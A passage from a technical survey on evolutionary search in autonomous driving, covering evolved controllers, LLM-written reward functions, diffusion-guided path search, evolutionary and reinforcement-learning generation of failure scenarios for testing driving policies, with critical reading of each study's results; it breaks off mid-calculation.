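In 2014 Koutnik, Schmidhuber and Gomez tried another form of compression in *Evolving deep unsupervised convolutional networks for vision-based reinforcement learning*. They put a convolutional network in front of the controller to reduce each image to a short list of features. An extremely small controller was then enough for a task that had previously required more than a million weights. They evolved both networks. In a later version, the image network's fitness depended on how far apart it placed the features of different images, so evolving it required no driving score.

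In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained the image network with gradients and evolved only the controller. Their task was CarRacing, a simple game viewed from above, in which a car scores by covering as much of a randomly generated track as it can in the least time. They recorded 10,000 drives with random actions and trained two networks on them. An autoencoder with 4,348,547 weights learned to compress each frame into 32 numbers. A recurrent network (one that carries a memory from step to step) with 422,368 weights learned to predict the next frame's 32 numbers, using a memory of 256 numbers. Neither network received a reward. The controller uses a single matrix to turn the 32 frame numbers and 256 memory numbers into steering, throttle and brake. It has 288 × 3 weights and 3 offsets, for a total of 867 parameters.

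To find these parameters, Ha and Schmidhuber used CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy). This algorithm samples each candidate $\theta_i$ from a bell-shaped distribution around a mean $m$, with a step size $\sigma$ and a covariance matrix $C$ that sets which parameters tend to vary together:

$$\theta_i = m + \sigma y_i, \qquad y_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0, C)$$

It then ranks the $\lambda$ candidates by fitness. In simplified form, the update is

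$$m \leftarrow m + \sigma \sum_{i=1}^{\mu} w_i\, y_{i:\lambda}, \qquad C \leftarrow (1-c)\,C + c \sum_{i=1}^{\mu} w_i\, y_{i:\lambda}\, y_{i:\lambda}^{\top}$$

where $y_{i:\lambda}$ is the step that led to the $i$-th best candidate, the $w_i$ give better candidates a larger share, and $c$ is a learning rate. The mean moves towards the best $\mu$ candidates. If most of them raised the same two parameters together, the entry of $C$ for that pair grows, and the next generation will tend to vary the two together. The full algorithm also lengthens $\sigma$ when successive moves of the mean agree in direction and shortens it when they cancel out.

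Ha and Schmidhuber used a population of 64 and measured each candidate's fitness by its average score over 16 random tracks. After 1,800 generations, a controller averaged 900.46 over 1,024 tracks. It scored 906 ± 21 in the official test of 100 tracks, just above the 900 needed to solve the game. The best earlier result they knew of was 838, and the published deep reinforcement learning methods they highlight for comparison had scored between 591 and 652.

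The evolved controller's performance depended on its gradient-trained memory as well as on CMA-ES. With only the 32 image features and no memory, the controller averaged 632, about the same as reinforcement learning. Adding a hidden layer raised the number of evolved parameters to 1,443 but the score only to 788. The controller without the hidden layer scored higher than that once it had the memory.

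In *Deep Neuroevolution of Recurrent and Discrete World Models* (2019), a genetic algorithm evolved this whole architecture on CarRacing, including the visual encoder. To see what the evolved encoder had learned, the researchers froze it and trained a decoder to reconstruct track images from its output. This worked with the champion's encoder but failed with random encoders from the first generation. Selection for driving performance can therefore produce a usable visual encoder, at least for images this simple.

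### Rewards

Reinforcement learning needs a reward at every step, but good driving is hard to write as a formula. *REvolve* (Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues, 2024) therefore evolved the reward function, using people's opinions of the resulting driving as the fitness. Evolution suits this task because no gradient connects those opinions to the reward code.

GPT-4 first writes 16 reward functions as Python programs, each a sum of components such as a smoothness term. Reinforcement learning then trains a separate policy on each reward function for 500,000 steps in the AirSim simulator. People watch pairs of 30- to 40-second clips of the policies, choose the one that drives better, and tick boxes for what they liked or disliked. Elo ratings computed from these choices serve as the reward functions' fitness scores.

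GPT-4 also creates new rewards from existing ones. Half the time, on average, it changes one component of a parent reward, and otherwise it combines the best components of two parents. Its prompt includes the evaluators' comments, so the changes are less random than ordinary mutations. To preserve variety, REvolve divides the rewards among 13 sub-populations with occasional migration, and keeps a new reward if its fitness at least matches the average of its sub-population. With only 16 rewards at the start, many sub-populations can have just one member, so there is little to combine until they grow.

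Seven generations of 16 rewards meant training 112 drivers. Each generation took about 50 hours on 16 A100 GPUs, or some 5,600 GPU-hours for a full run, and Hazra and colleagues could afford only two random seeds. A fresh group of evaluators then compared the best drivers:

| Driver | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Human | 1586 |
| REvolve | 1575 |
| REvolve with automatic feedback | 1529 |
| Eureka with human feedback | 1499 |
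| Eureka with automatic feedback | 1411 |
| Trained on an expert-designed reward | 1397 |

Eureka, an earlier method, generates the same number of rewards but keeps only the best one each time. REvolve scored 76 Elo points higher than Eureka with human feedback, which on the standard scale means it would win about 61% of comparisons between them. The human driver would beat REvolve in only 52%. Combining mutation and combination also worked better than using either alone. These results are decent evidence for keeping a population, though they come from only two seeds.

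The near-tie with the human driver is weak evidence of safety, because evaluators watching a short clip can easily miss a failure that occurs once every few minutes. Hazra and colleagues also trained new drivers on the best rewards in an environment with heavier traffic, where a full drive lasts 1,000 steps. The human completed every drive, while REvolve's driver lasted 135 steps on average, Eureka's 99 and the expert reward's 71. REvolve's driver still scored 0.68 on the hand-designed fitness scale, against the human's 0.75, which makes the scale a poor guide to safety. They suspect the early failures came from the driver's vision module, which sometimes missed oncoming cars, a problem that a better reward can't fully make up for.

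*DriveMind* (2025), which includes REvolve among its baselines, raises a further risk: the language model may write invalid code or a reward that overfits.

### Plans

Evolution can also search for a new plan every time the car needs one. *Diffusion-ES* (Yang, Su and colleagues, 2024) evolves paths that cover eight seconds at two positions per second. Each position has two coordinates and a heading, so a path is 48 numbers. Mutation is difficult because random changes to these numbers usually produce a jagged path that no car could follow.

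Yang and colleagues solved this with a diffusion model trained on recorded vehicle paths. The model has learned only what driven paths look like and receives no information about the current scene. It generates an initial population of 128 paths, and the search then runs for 20 iterations.

First, a simple simulation drives each path and returns a reward $R$ for safety, progress, comfort and obeying traffic rules. Selection then draws 128 paths with replacement, with probabilities

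$$q(x_i) = \frac{\exp(\tau R(x_i))}{\sum_j \exp(\tau R(x_j))}$$

Suppose three paths have rewards of 0.9, 0.6 and 0, where the last one hits a parked van. With $\tau = 5$, their probabilities are 81%, 18% and 1%. Most of the new population will be copies of the first path, some of the second, and few, if any, of the path that crashes.

Diffusion-ES mutates each copy by adding a little noise, much as EvaDrive does to its path features, and then removing it with the diffusion model. The new path differs from its parent but still resembles something a person might drive, perhaps passing the van a little earlier or more slowly. The noise covers five diffusion steps in early iterations and falls to one by the end, so the search explores widely at first and then refines. After the last iteration, the car follows the path with the highest reward. Unlike EvaDrive, Diffusion-ES scores its paths by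 direct simulation and keeps its network fixed throughout.

The test was nuPlan, a closed-loop benchmark built from real driving logs, in the version where other vehicles react to the car. The planner receives nearly exact object positions, so these results cover planning without perception:

| Planner | nuPlan driving score |
|---|---|
| Diffusion-ES | 92 |
| PDM-Closed | 92 |
| IDM, a rule-based planner | 77 |
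| PlanCNN, trained by imitation | 72 |
| UrbanDriver, trained by imitation | 65 |
| Diffusion policy, trained by imitation | 50 |

Diffusion-ES's large lead over the imitation-trained planners comes partly from its reward, which Yang and colleagues adapted from PDM-Closed's scoring function and which follows the benchmark's metrics. Unlike the other networks, Diffusion-ES optimises something close to the test score before every move.

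A much shorter search also scored almost as well. The full version takes 5.85 seconds per plan, too slow for the simulator, which requires two plans per second. Yang and colleagues cut the population to 32, the iterations to two and the model's denoising steps from 100 to 10. The search then tried 64 mutated paths instead of 2,560, and planning time fell to 0.50 seconds, but the score fell only to 91. The small drop probably reflects how easy nuPlan is, since PDM-Closed scores 92 without being able to change lanes.

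The search's capabilities are clearer on harder tasks. Yang and colleagues wrote eight instructions for difficult scenes, such as weaving through dense traffic, and had a language model turn them into reward code. Diffusion-ES outperformed PDM-Closed on these tasks. On four of the eight, it also outperformed a variant of PDM-Closed that could change lanes.

Yang and colleagues also compared Diffusion-ES with gradient guidance on a lane-following task with a differentiable reward. Diffusion-ES had a lane error of 0.61, against 1.22 for a diffusion model that followed the reward's gradient and 2.34 for an evolutionary search without diffusion. They suggest that the gradient is unreliable while a path is still noisy. The comparison covers only 14 scenes, but it shows that having a gradient doesn't guarantee a better plan.

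### The cost of evolving a large network

In the work since 2018 with published search budgets, the evolved part was small or the number of candidates low:

| Work | What evolution searched | Evaluations | What gradients trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ha and Schmidhuber | 867 controller parameters | 1.84 million drives | Image and memory networks |
| Hazra and colleagues | Reward programs | 112 trained drivers | The drivers |
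| Yang and colleagues | 48 numbers per path | 2,560 mutated paths per plan | The diffusion model |

A modern camera-based policy is much larger. ResNet34, the image network in EvaDrive, has about 21 million weights alone, and planners with bigger image networks have hundreds of millions. Full CMA-ES can't be used at this size because its covariance matrix, which has about 376,000 distinct entries for 867 parameters, would have about 220 trillion for 21 million. Ha and Schmidhuber say it works well for up to a few thousand parameters.

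Simpler evolutionary algorithms don't need this matrix. In *Deep Neuroevolution*, researchers at Uber used a plain genetic algorithm to evolve networks with over four million weights to play Atari games and control a simulated humanoid. Network size therefore has no fixed limit, but simulation time remains a problem. If Ha and Schmidhuber's 1.84 million drives had each lasted a minute in CARLA at real-time speed, a single simulator would have needed three and a half years to run them.

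Each of those drives also yields only one number, the total score, to guide the whole network. Imitation learning gets feedback on every weight from every recorded moment, without a simulator. Even reinforcement learning can need far less simulation. Each of REvolve's drivers trained on 500,000 simulator steps, while CMA-ES used more than 500,000 entire drives, although the two tasks are too different for a precise comparison. With recordings and gradients available, researchers have had little reason to evolve all the weights.

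Recent work weakens one part of this argument. Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, sped up evolution strategies about a hundredfold for networks with billions of parameters and large populations. Normally each candidate needs its own altered copy of every weight matrix, and GPUs handle many different matrices inefficiently. Their method, EGGROLL, restricts each candidate's change to a product of two thin matrices, $AB^\top$, so that for an input $x$

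$$x\,(W + \sigma AB^\top) = xW + \sigma\,(xA)B^\top$$

All candidates share the large multiplication by $W$, and only the small second term differs. For a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix, the rank-one version needs 2,000 random numbers per candidate instead of a million. Training then runs at up to 91% of the speed of running the network without training it. *EGGROLL, Unrolled* (2026) takes up the same low-rank approach.

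With EGGROLL, evaluating the network takes little compute, but each candidate driver would still need its own simulated drives with camera images. A learned simulator on the same GPU might reduce the compute those drives need. Ha and Schmidhuber evolved a controller for a shooting game entirely inside a network's predictions of the game. In the real game, the controller survived 1,092 steps on average, above the 750 required to solve the task. A learned simulator for city traffic would have to be much more accurate, because selection would also favour drivers that benefit from its errors.

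## Evolutionary search for scenarios that cause failures

A few dozen numbers can describe a traffic situation, which makes scenarios much easier to evolve than a network's millions of weights. Researchers keep the policy fixed and evolve the traffic and weather until the car crashes or leaves the road.

### The test loop

The first step is to write the scenario as a list of parameters. *Drivora* (Cheng, Briand and Zhou, 2026) describes a testing framework for CARLA with a typical encoding, which lists the ego vehicle's route; the model, route and start time of every other vehicle and pedestrian; the position of each obstacle; the weather; and how long each traffic light stays green, yellow and red. A manoeuvre by another vehicle, such as a lane change, becomes a series of points that the vehicle follows.

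The simulator then runs each scenario with the policy at the wheel. An oracle, which is a rule such as "no collisions", decides whether the policy passed. The fitness is a separate number, and common choices are:

- the smallest distance between the ego vehicle and any other road user, $\min_t d(t)$
- the smallest time to collision, $\min_t d(t)/c(t)$, where $c$ is the speed at which the gap is closing
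- the smallest distance to the edge of the road or to an oncoming lane.

In all three cases, a lower value means the policy came closer to failing.

The oracle alone would make a poor fitness function. If no scenario in the first generation causes a crash, they all score zero and selection is random. A graded fitness function scores a near miss higher than an uneventful drive, so the search can improve scenarios before it finds a failure.

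### One generation of a cut-in

Suppose the ego vehicle drives at 20 m/s and a slower car moves into its lane. The search can vary the gap $g$ between the cars, from 5 to 40 metres, and the other car's speed $v$, from 8 to 20 m/s. The policy takes one second to react and then brakes at 6 m/s² until it matches the other car's speed. With a closing speed of $c = 20 - v$, the smallest distance between the cars is

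$$d_{\min} = g - c - \frac{c^2}{12}$$

and a negative result means a crash. The first generation has four random scenarios:

| Scenario | Gap | Other car's speed | Smallest distance | Smallest time to collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 m | 14 m/s | 21.0 m | 4.0 s |
| B | 15 m | 17 m/s | 11.3 m | 4.0 s |
| C | 35 m | 10 m/s | 16.7 m | 2.5 s |
| D | 25 m | 12 m/s | 11.7 m | 2.1 s |

None of them causes a crash. The fitness is the smallest distance, so selection picks B and D as parents. Crossover swaps their speeds. One child gets B's gap and D's speed (15 m, 12 m/s), and the other gets D's gap and B's speed (25 m, 17 m/s). Mutation then lowers the first child's speed to 11 m/s and the second child's gap to 23 m. The first child causes a crash, in which the ego vehicle hits the other car at a relative speed of 3 m/s. The second child causes no crash, and its smallest distance is 19.3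 m. If the algorithm keeps the best four of all six scenarios, the next generation consists of the first child, B, D and C.

The choice of fitness measure affects which scenarios the search tries. If fitness were based on time to collision, the search would have selected C and D instead. Their more dangerous child has a gap of 25 m and a speed of 10 m/s, and even after the same mutation of 1 m/s it misses a crash by 3.9 m. The search would probably still find a crash, but later.

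The example also shows how a search can find crashes that are not the policy's fault. The crash it found is avoidable, because a car that reacted a tenth of a second sooner would just have missed. But if the search continues and rewards higher impact speeds, it will move towards a gap of 5 m and a speed of 8 m/s. At that closing speed, even a car that braked instantly at 6 m/s² would need a gap of 12 m to avoid a collision. Such a crash is little evidence about the policy, and filters for solvable scenarios are meant to remove it.

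### AutoFuzz

*Neural Network Guided Evolutionary Fuzzing for Finding Traffic Violations of Autonomous Vehicles* (Zhong, Kaiser and Ray, 2021) presents AutoFuzz, a tool that implements this loop. Fuzzing tests software by repeatedly mutating a program's inputs until the program misbehaves. Random changes to a driving scenario often produce invalid scenarios, such as two cars in the same place, and rejecting them wastes simulator time.

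AutoFuzz prevents most of this with a grammar taken from the simulator's programming interface. The grammar lists what a scene can contain (a map, the ego vehicle, other objects and the background) and gives each field a range. A user can add linear constraints, such as limiting one car's target speed to at most half of another's. AutoFuzz resamples any values that break a constraint.

Zhong and colleagues based their scenarios on the commonest situations before real crashes in US government statistics. In one of them, the ego vehicle turns right behind a car that slows down for a pedestrian. It has 26 parameters, of which three are fixed counts of pedestrians, vehicles and static objects. Some of the others are:

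| Parameter | Range |
|---|---|
| Weather and lighting | 15 presets |
| Pedestrian's walking speed | 0 to 4 m/s |
| Distance at which the pedestrian starts to move | 10 to 50 m |
| Leading car's initial speed | 2 to 5 m/s |
| Leading car's speed after slowing down | 0 to 2 m/s |
| Leading car's colour | 5 options |

For collisions, AutoFuzz's fitness function is a weighted sum of three measures: the ego vehicle's speed at impact, its smallest distance to other objects, and how close the object was to the centre of the camera's view. The last measure favours crashes with things the policy could have seen. For lane departures, the function combines the distance to the oncoming lane, the distance to the road's edge, and the deviation from the route.

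Parents come from tournaments, in which two scenarios meet and the fitter one wins. For each number, crossover places two children around the parents' values $p_1$ and $p_2$:

$$c_{1,2} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(1 \pm \beta)\,p_1 + (1 \mp \beta)\,p_2\big]$$

With parents of 10 and 20 and a random $\beta$ of 1.2, the children are 9 and 21. Mutation then changes about five parameters per child.

#### Filtering candidates with a network

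Simulating one scenario takes about 40 seconds, while creating an entire generation of scenarios takes about 10. AutoFuzz therefore creates more candidates than it can simulate and uses a small neural network, with one hidden layer of 150 units, to discard the least promising. Every generation, AutoFuzz retrains the network on all the scenarios simulated so far to predict which ones end in a violation, then ranks the new candidates by the network's confidence that they will.

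This network is a surrogate model for the simulator and the policy together. Unlike them, it is cheap to run and has a gradient, and AutoFuzz uses that gradient for a further mutation. For a candidate $x$ in which the network has low confidence $f(x)$, it repeatedly takes a small step

$$\delta = \lambda\,\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x}$$

towards higher confidence, much like projected gradient descent on an image. It cuts off values outside their allowed ranges, and if the change breaks a constraint, a linear regression moves it back towards valid values. The process ends when the confidence passes 0.9, when the candidate becomes too similar to a known violation, or after 255 steps. These steps are small, but together they can carry a candidate anywhere in the search space.

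Zhong and colleagues check only the change against the constraints, arguing that a valid scenario plus a valid change gives a valid scenario. This works for their example, in which one speed must be at most half another, but it can fail for a rule with a positive limit. For example, if two speeds must total at most 10 m/s, a scenario with a total of 8 m/s and a change that adds 5 m/s both pass, but the new total is 13 m/s.

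AutoFuzz computes the gradient from the surrogate, so it needs no access to the driving policy's internals. But the surrogate can be wrong, especially where small changes to a scenario change the outcome. In one case, the policy hit a pedestrian hidden by the leading car when that car drove at 3 m/s. When the car drove at 4 m/s, the policy detected the pedestrian earlier and stopped, and when it drove at 2 m/s, the policy was driving slowly enough to stop in time. Results from only the two safe speeds would have given little reason to test 3 m/s.

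### Counting distinct failures

Once a search has found a crash, it can produce many near-copies by changing irrelevant details, such as the colour of a car parked two streets away. AutoFuzz counts a violation as unique only if a minimum share of its parameters differs from those of every earlier violation of the same type. Categorical parameters, such as colour, differ if their values are not identical, while numerical parameters differ if the gap between their values exceeds a set fraction of the parameter's range. For example, with a range of 0 to 10 m/s and a threshold of 15%, speeds of 3 and 4 m/s count as the same.

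Without such a rule, the search finds mostly duplicates. Zhong and colleagues compared AutoFuzz with AV-Fuzzer, an earlier tool originally aimed at Apollo, Baidu's modular driving system. Only 10% to 24% of the violations that AV-Fuzzer found were unique, depending on the scenario, compared with 97% to 100% for AutoFuzz, which discards near-copies before simulating them. AV-Fuzzer keeps just four scenarios at a time and restarts local searches from copies of the best one, so it kept finding rear-end collisions with the leading car and never found the hidden pedestrian.

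The number of unique violations depends heavily on the thresholds. After 300 simulations of the same policy, AutoFuzz and two rivals based on NSGA-II had found:

| Share of parameters that must differ | Required difference, as share of range | AutoFuzz | NSGA-II with network and duplicate filter | NSGA-II with decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 5% | 175 | 110 | 138 |
| 50% | 10% | 169 | 131 | 92 |
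| 50% | 20% | 35 | 31 | 16 |
| 75% | 5% | 26 | 16 | 1 |
| 75% | 10% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

AutoFuzz ranked first wherever any method found something, so the ranking is fairly robust. The absolute numbers mean little by themselves. The result in the last row arose because the methods could no longer generate scenarios that were different enough, not because the policy had become safer.

It is also unclear which thresholds the main experiments used. The text gives the defaults as 10% of parameters differing by 50% of their range, while the results table implies 50% of parameters differing by 10%. If the text is right, changing three parameters is enough, so the same rear-end collision would count again if the leading car had a different colour and model and a different type of pedestrian stood nearby. If the table is right, about half the parameters must change, but they can still be irrelevant ones.

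Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that they would rather count distinct causes, such as a pedestrian detected too late. But that would require knowing the policy's internals, and even then engineers don't agree on when two crashes have the same cause.

### What AutoFuzz found

Only one of the four tested controllers, LBC, is an end-to-end driving policy. It is named after the 2019 method Learning by Cheating and drives using camera images. Two others are rule-based and receive the exact state of all objects from the simulator. In the right-turn scenario, 700 simulations produced 575 unique violations for LBC, 80 for one rule-based controller and 70 for the other. The rule-based controllers' perfect knowledge of their surroundings probably accounts for much of the difference.

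By this definition, LBC thus failed in a new way in more than four out of five simulations. The search picks scenarios that are likely to cause trouble, so this figure isn't a crash rate for ordinary driving. It does suggest that failures in this policy were easy to find and that finding different ones was harder.

For the main comparison, Zhong and colleagues ran each method on LBC six times in each of four scenarios, with 1,200 simulations per run. All methods except AV-Fuzzer used the first 500 simulations to collect initial scenarios. AutoFuzz found 41 to 135 more unique violations than the next-best method, an increase of 10% to 39%, though a summary elsewhere in the paper gives 9% to 41%. Six runs is a small sample, but the reported p-value of 0.00395 is what the test gives when all six runs of one method beat all six of the other.

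The comparison favours AutoFuzz in one respect, because most of the rival methods come from tests of driver-assistance functions and look for the most severe failures rather than the largest number of different ones. The fairest comparison is with the version of NSGA-II to which Zhong and colleagues added a duplicate filter and a continually retrained network. AutoFuzz found more distinct failures than that version too, and removing either its filter network or its gradient-guided mutation reduced the number it found.

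The fourth controller, Apollo 6.0, was tested in a different simulator. In 240 simulations of a left turn, AutoFuzz found 76 unique collisions, compared with 51 for the strengthened NSGA-II and 16 for AV-Fuzzer. Apollo is modular and received the true state of the traffic lights, so this result shows that the search works on another type of system but adds no evidence about end-to-end policies.

Zhong and colleagues tried to exclude crashes that were not the ego vehicle's fault by counting a collision only if the ego vehicle was still moving. For the three controllers tested in CARLA, the collision also had to happen within view of the front camera. They checked a sample of the counted collisions by hand and judged that better driving would have avoided them. These rules exclude crashes in which another car hits the ego vehicle from behind, but not crashes in which a pedestrian steps out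 too late for any driver to brake.

### Retraining on the failures

The retraining experiment offers better evidence that many of the crashes were avoidable. For each of four scenarios, Zhong and colleagues randomly picked 200 of LBC's collisions, 100 for retraining and 100 for testing. One of the rule-based controllers then drove the 100 retraining cases from each scenario. It completed 64, 47, 91 and 64 of them successfully, about two thirds overall, so at least those collisions were avoidable.

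LBC trained for one pass on the camera images from these successful drives, about 2,000 in all. It then avoided a violation in 82, 76, 100 and 75 of the held-out failures. The claim that retraining cut violations by 75% to 100% is based on these counts.

The test scenarios were new to the network but came from the same search over the same four situations, so the result doesn't show that LBC improved at other junctions or in other traffic. Zhong and colleagues also don't report whether the retrained network still passed scenarios it had passed before. If it had only learned to brake more often, it could do well on this test but badly on an ordinary route.

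Another problem is that the old network had failed in every test scenario. Some failures depend on tiny details, as with the leading car at 3 m/s, and almost any change to the network could turn them into successes. A control would have been LBC fine-tuned on the same amount of ordinary driving and run on the same 400 scenarios. The improvement is large enough that some of it is probably real, but the experiment can't show how much came from better driving and how much would have followed from any change to the network.

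### When a rerun gives a different result

A failure may also disappear without any change to the policy. Software engineers call a test flaky if it can both pass and fail with nothing changed. *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables* (2025) points out that CARLA can behave differently on repeated runs with identical settings. By default, CARLA doesn't log how many of the requested vehicles and pedestrians it placed in the scene. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) attributes such variation in simulators to physics calculations, image rendering and concurrent processes.

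In *Evaluating the impact of flaky simulators on testing autonomous driving systems*, Amini, Naseri and Nejati studied how flaky simulators affect driving tests. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) reports that the same test can also have different outcomes in different simulators.

Estimates of how often simulated driving tests are flaky vary widely. *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026) reports that Osikowicz and colleagues found about a third of driving scenarios in CARLA to be potentially flaky. In *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022), only 1% to 5% of tests were flaky, depending on the definition of a failed test, and the researchers discarded them. The rate probably depends heavily on the type of test and the simulator.

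Evolutionary search makes the problem worse because it keeps scenarios that went badly once. Suppose a scenario leads to a crash in half of its runs. The search records a failure and breeds from the scenario if the first run crashes, but may drop it if the first run goes well. The final list will therefore contain more unlucky runs than a random sample would.

Flakiness could also have inflated the results of the retraining experiment. If a third of the held-out failures were flaky, with an even chance of failing each time, the old network would have passed about 17 of every 100 on a rerun. The retrained network passed 75 to 100 of every 100, so flakiness alone is unlikely to explain the improvement. But 17 points is still large enough to matter, and rerunning the old network on the same scenarios would have measured the effect.

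### Inconsistent behaviour without a crash

A policy can drive badly without causing a collision during a test, for example by failing to slow down near a pedestrian. *Using Cooperative Co-evolutionary Search to Generate Metamorphic Test Cases* (Yousefizadeh, Gu and colleagues, 2024) presents CoCoMEGA, a tool that searches for such failures. It runs a scenario twice, once unchanged and once with a change, and checks whether the policy's behaviour changes as it should. This method, called metamorphic testing, avoids having to define the correct action in every situation.

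Yousefizadeh and colleagues took 13 rules from earlier research and sorted them into three groups. The first group requires the car to drive at least 20% slower after a change such as adding a pedestrian or turning day into night. The second requires the steering angle to stay within one degree of its original value when the weather changes. The third also requires steady steering when the search changes the size, speed or position of road users.

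The two runs rarely line up in time, since a pedestrian who appears earlier makes the car brake earlier. CoCoMEGA therefore matches moments with dynamic time warping, which stretches or compresses the two recordings within limits to find the best fit. It then considers only the period in which the rule should apply, for instance while the pedestrian is close. For the slow-down rules, the severity of a violation is

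$$E(s,q) = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{(i,j)\in T}\big(v_q(j) - 0.8\,v_s(i)\big)$$

where $T$ is the set of matched moments, $v_s$ the speed in the original scenario $s$ and $v_q$ the speed after the change $q$. If the car drove at 10 without the pedestrian and 9.5 with her, it should have driven at 8 or less, and the severity is 1.5.

CoCoMEGA evolves two populations of seven members each, one of scenarios and one of changes. It tests each scenario in combination with changes from a small archive, and the best combination determines the scenario's fitness. Changes get their fitness the same way. The algorithm can thus find that a change, such as a child at a particular spot on the kerb, works well in several scenarios. To preserve variety, it removes the fitness of all but the best members in any cluster of similar ones and fills most of the archive with members that differ from those already there.

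Yousefizadeh and colleagues tested one driving system, InterFuser, which combines cameras and lidar and was among the best on CARLA's public leaderboard at the time. They ran each search method ten times with 200 simulations. Averaged over many thresholds for severity and difference, CoCoMEGA found 83% more distinct violations than a standard genetic algorithm and 87% more than random search. The absolute numbers were small, averaging 3.8 per run for CoCoMEGA, 1.8 for the genetic algorithm and 2.1 for random search at a middle setting of these thresholds.

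The standard genetic algorithm was hardly better than chance, and slightly worse at that setting. With only 200 simulations, an ordinary evolutionary search has little time to improve on its first generation. The simpler methods could beat CoCoMEGA when mild violations were included and violations had to differ greatly from one another to be counted.

CoCoMEGA's two populations may contribute little to its performance. It found 91% more violations with its diversity mechanisms than without them, and 83% more than the standard genetic algorithm. Without those mechanisms, it must therefore have found about as many violations as the standard algorithm. A standard genetic algorithm with the same diversity mechanisms might have done as well as the full CoCoMEGA, but Yousefizadeh and colleagues didn't test one.

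No method found a violation in the weather group, and the paper suggests that InterFuser handles changes in the weather well. The result is also mildly reassuring about flakiness. Because the method compares two simulations, random variation between runs can look like inconsistent driving, but here it never changed the steering enough to count as a violation.

However, a broken rule isn't always a fault. One rule in the third group requires the steering to stay the same when an obstacle in the car's way gets larger, even though the car may well need to swerve wider. Yousefizadeh and colleagues showed the 50 most severe violations to three safety experts, who rated their agreement that each posed a safety risk at 4.5, 4.1 and 4.5 out of 5 on average. These ratings support treating the most severe violations as faults, but not the milder ones that make up much of the total.

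### Newer driving systems

LBC dates from 2019, and much of the earlier testing software ran on a simulator that its maker has since discontinued. More recent work uses CARLA and stronger policies such as InterFuser.

Drivora, the framework whose encoding was described at the start of this section, connects five existing search methods to 12 driving systems, including modular systems, end-to-end policies and drivers built on vision-language models, which process both images and text. The number of tests grows almost in proportion to the number of simulator copies run in parallel, which eases the tight budgets that limited CoCoMEGA.

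Cheng and colleagues have so far published only sample failures, not a systematic comparison of the 12 systems. In one failure, a vision-language driver misread a speed-limit sign as a stop sign and stayed where it was. A search that rewarded only near misses could easily overlook this failure, because a stationary car may never come close to anything. In another, three cars controlled by the same system blocked one another and none moved, which a test with a single ego vehicle could not have revealed.

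## Adversarial drivers trained by reinforcement learning

The searches in the previous section fix another car's route, speed and timing before the simulation starts. If the ego vehicle brakes earlier than expected, the other car carries on as planned. Reinforcement learning can instead produce a policy that chooses the other car's action at every moment. If the ego vehicle brakes early, this adversarial driver can also slow down and cut in later.

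Long, detailed scenarios are also hard to search as a whole. In *Many-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of DNN-Enabled Systems*, Ul Haq, Shin and Briand (2022) vary traffic and weather over up to 2,500 steps, with 17 possible small changes at each. That allows about $10^{3076}$ sequences. An evolutionary algorithm scores a sequence only after its simulation has finished, whereas a learning adversary gets a reward after every step and can apply what it learns in one situation to similar ones.

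Tests with a reactive adversary are harder to repeat, though. Engineers can replay a fixed scenario on the next version of a driving policy and compare the outcomes. But a reactive adversary will behave differently against the new version, so the two results come from slightly different tests.

The two main precursors of this work come from outside driving. In *Adversarial Policies*, published in 2020, Gleave and colleagues kept a simulated robot's policy fixed and trained an opponent to beat it. The opponents often won by moving in strange ways that disrupted the victim's policy, without tackling the robot. Adaptive stress testing began in aviation, where Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues applied it to collision-avoidance systems in 2015. Koren and colleagues, from the same group, extended it to cars in 2018 and used reinforcement learning to find collisions.

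### Observations, actions and reward

At each step $t$, the adversary's policy $\pi_\phi$ receives an observation $o_t$, chooses an action $a_t$ and gets a reward $r_t$. Training adjusts its weights $\phi$ to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big], \qquad a_t \sim \pi_\phi(\cdot \mid o_t)$$

where $\gamma$ is slightly below 1, so that early rewards count for more. The driving policy under test stays fixed, and the adversary needs no access to its internals.

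The adversary usually gets its observations directly from the simulator, even if the ego vehicle drives by camera. In *Quantitative Representation of Autonomous Driving Scenario Difficulty Based on Adversarial Policy Search*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) give the adversary five numbers: its distance from the ego vehicle along the road and across it, the difference in their speeds, and its own speed and acceleration. The adversary chooses a target speed and a target position across the lane, and a separate planner draws a smooth path to them. Other adversaries set acceleration and steering directly, or only choose whether to speed up, slow down or hold their speed.

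The reward serves the same purpose as the fitness function in an evolutionary search. It typically combines a small term for getting close to the ego vehicle with a large one for a collision.

### Why a collision reward leads to ramming

Suppose the adversary is driving in the next lane, slightly ahead of the ego vehicle, and has three options. It can swerve into the ego vehicle's side, which causes a collision in 95% of attempts. It can cut in and brake, which causes a collision in 60% of attempts because the driving policy reacts late. Or it can stay in its lane, which never causes a collision. If any collision earns a reward of 1, the expected rewards are 0.95, 0.60 and 0, so training produces an adversary that rams the ego vehicle.

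These collisions, like the unavoidable cut-ins in the previous section, are little help in judging the driving policy, because a careful policy would crash in the same 95% of drives as a careless one.

In *Adversarial Safety-Critical Scenario Generation using Naturalistic Human Driving Priors*, Hao, Cui and colleagues (2024) trained an adversary in simulation with no limits on its actions. They rewarded it for closing the distance to the tested car, added 1 for hitting that car and subtracted 1 for hitting anyone else. The adversary's acceleration ranged from −6.7 to 10.6 m/s², compared with −3.1 to 2.1 m/s² in ordinary simulated traffic. At 10.6 m/s², a car would accelerate from standstill to 100 km/h in 2.6 seconds. Some of the resulting collisions were T-shaped or even rear to rear. The tested car was controlled by a rule-based model that was given all positions, not by a camera-based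 policy.

### Keeping the adversary plausible

Adaptive stress testing makes unlikely behaviour expensive. In its basic form, the total reward is

$$R = \sum_t \log p(a_t \mid s_t) - M\,[\text{no failure}]$$

where $p$ is the probability of an action in ordinary traffic and the penalty $M$ applies only if the simulation ends without a failure. Say that human drivers ram a neighbour in one such situation in a million, and cut in and brake in one in a thousand. The logarithms are −13.8 and −6.9, and carrying on costs practically nothing. With $M = 15$, the expected rewards are

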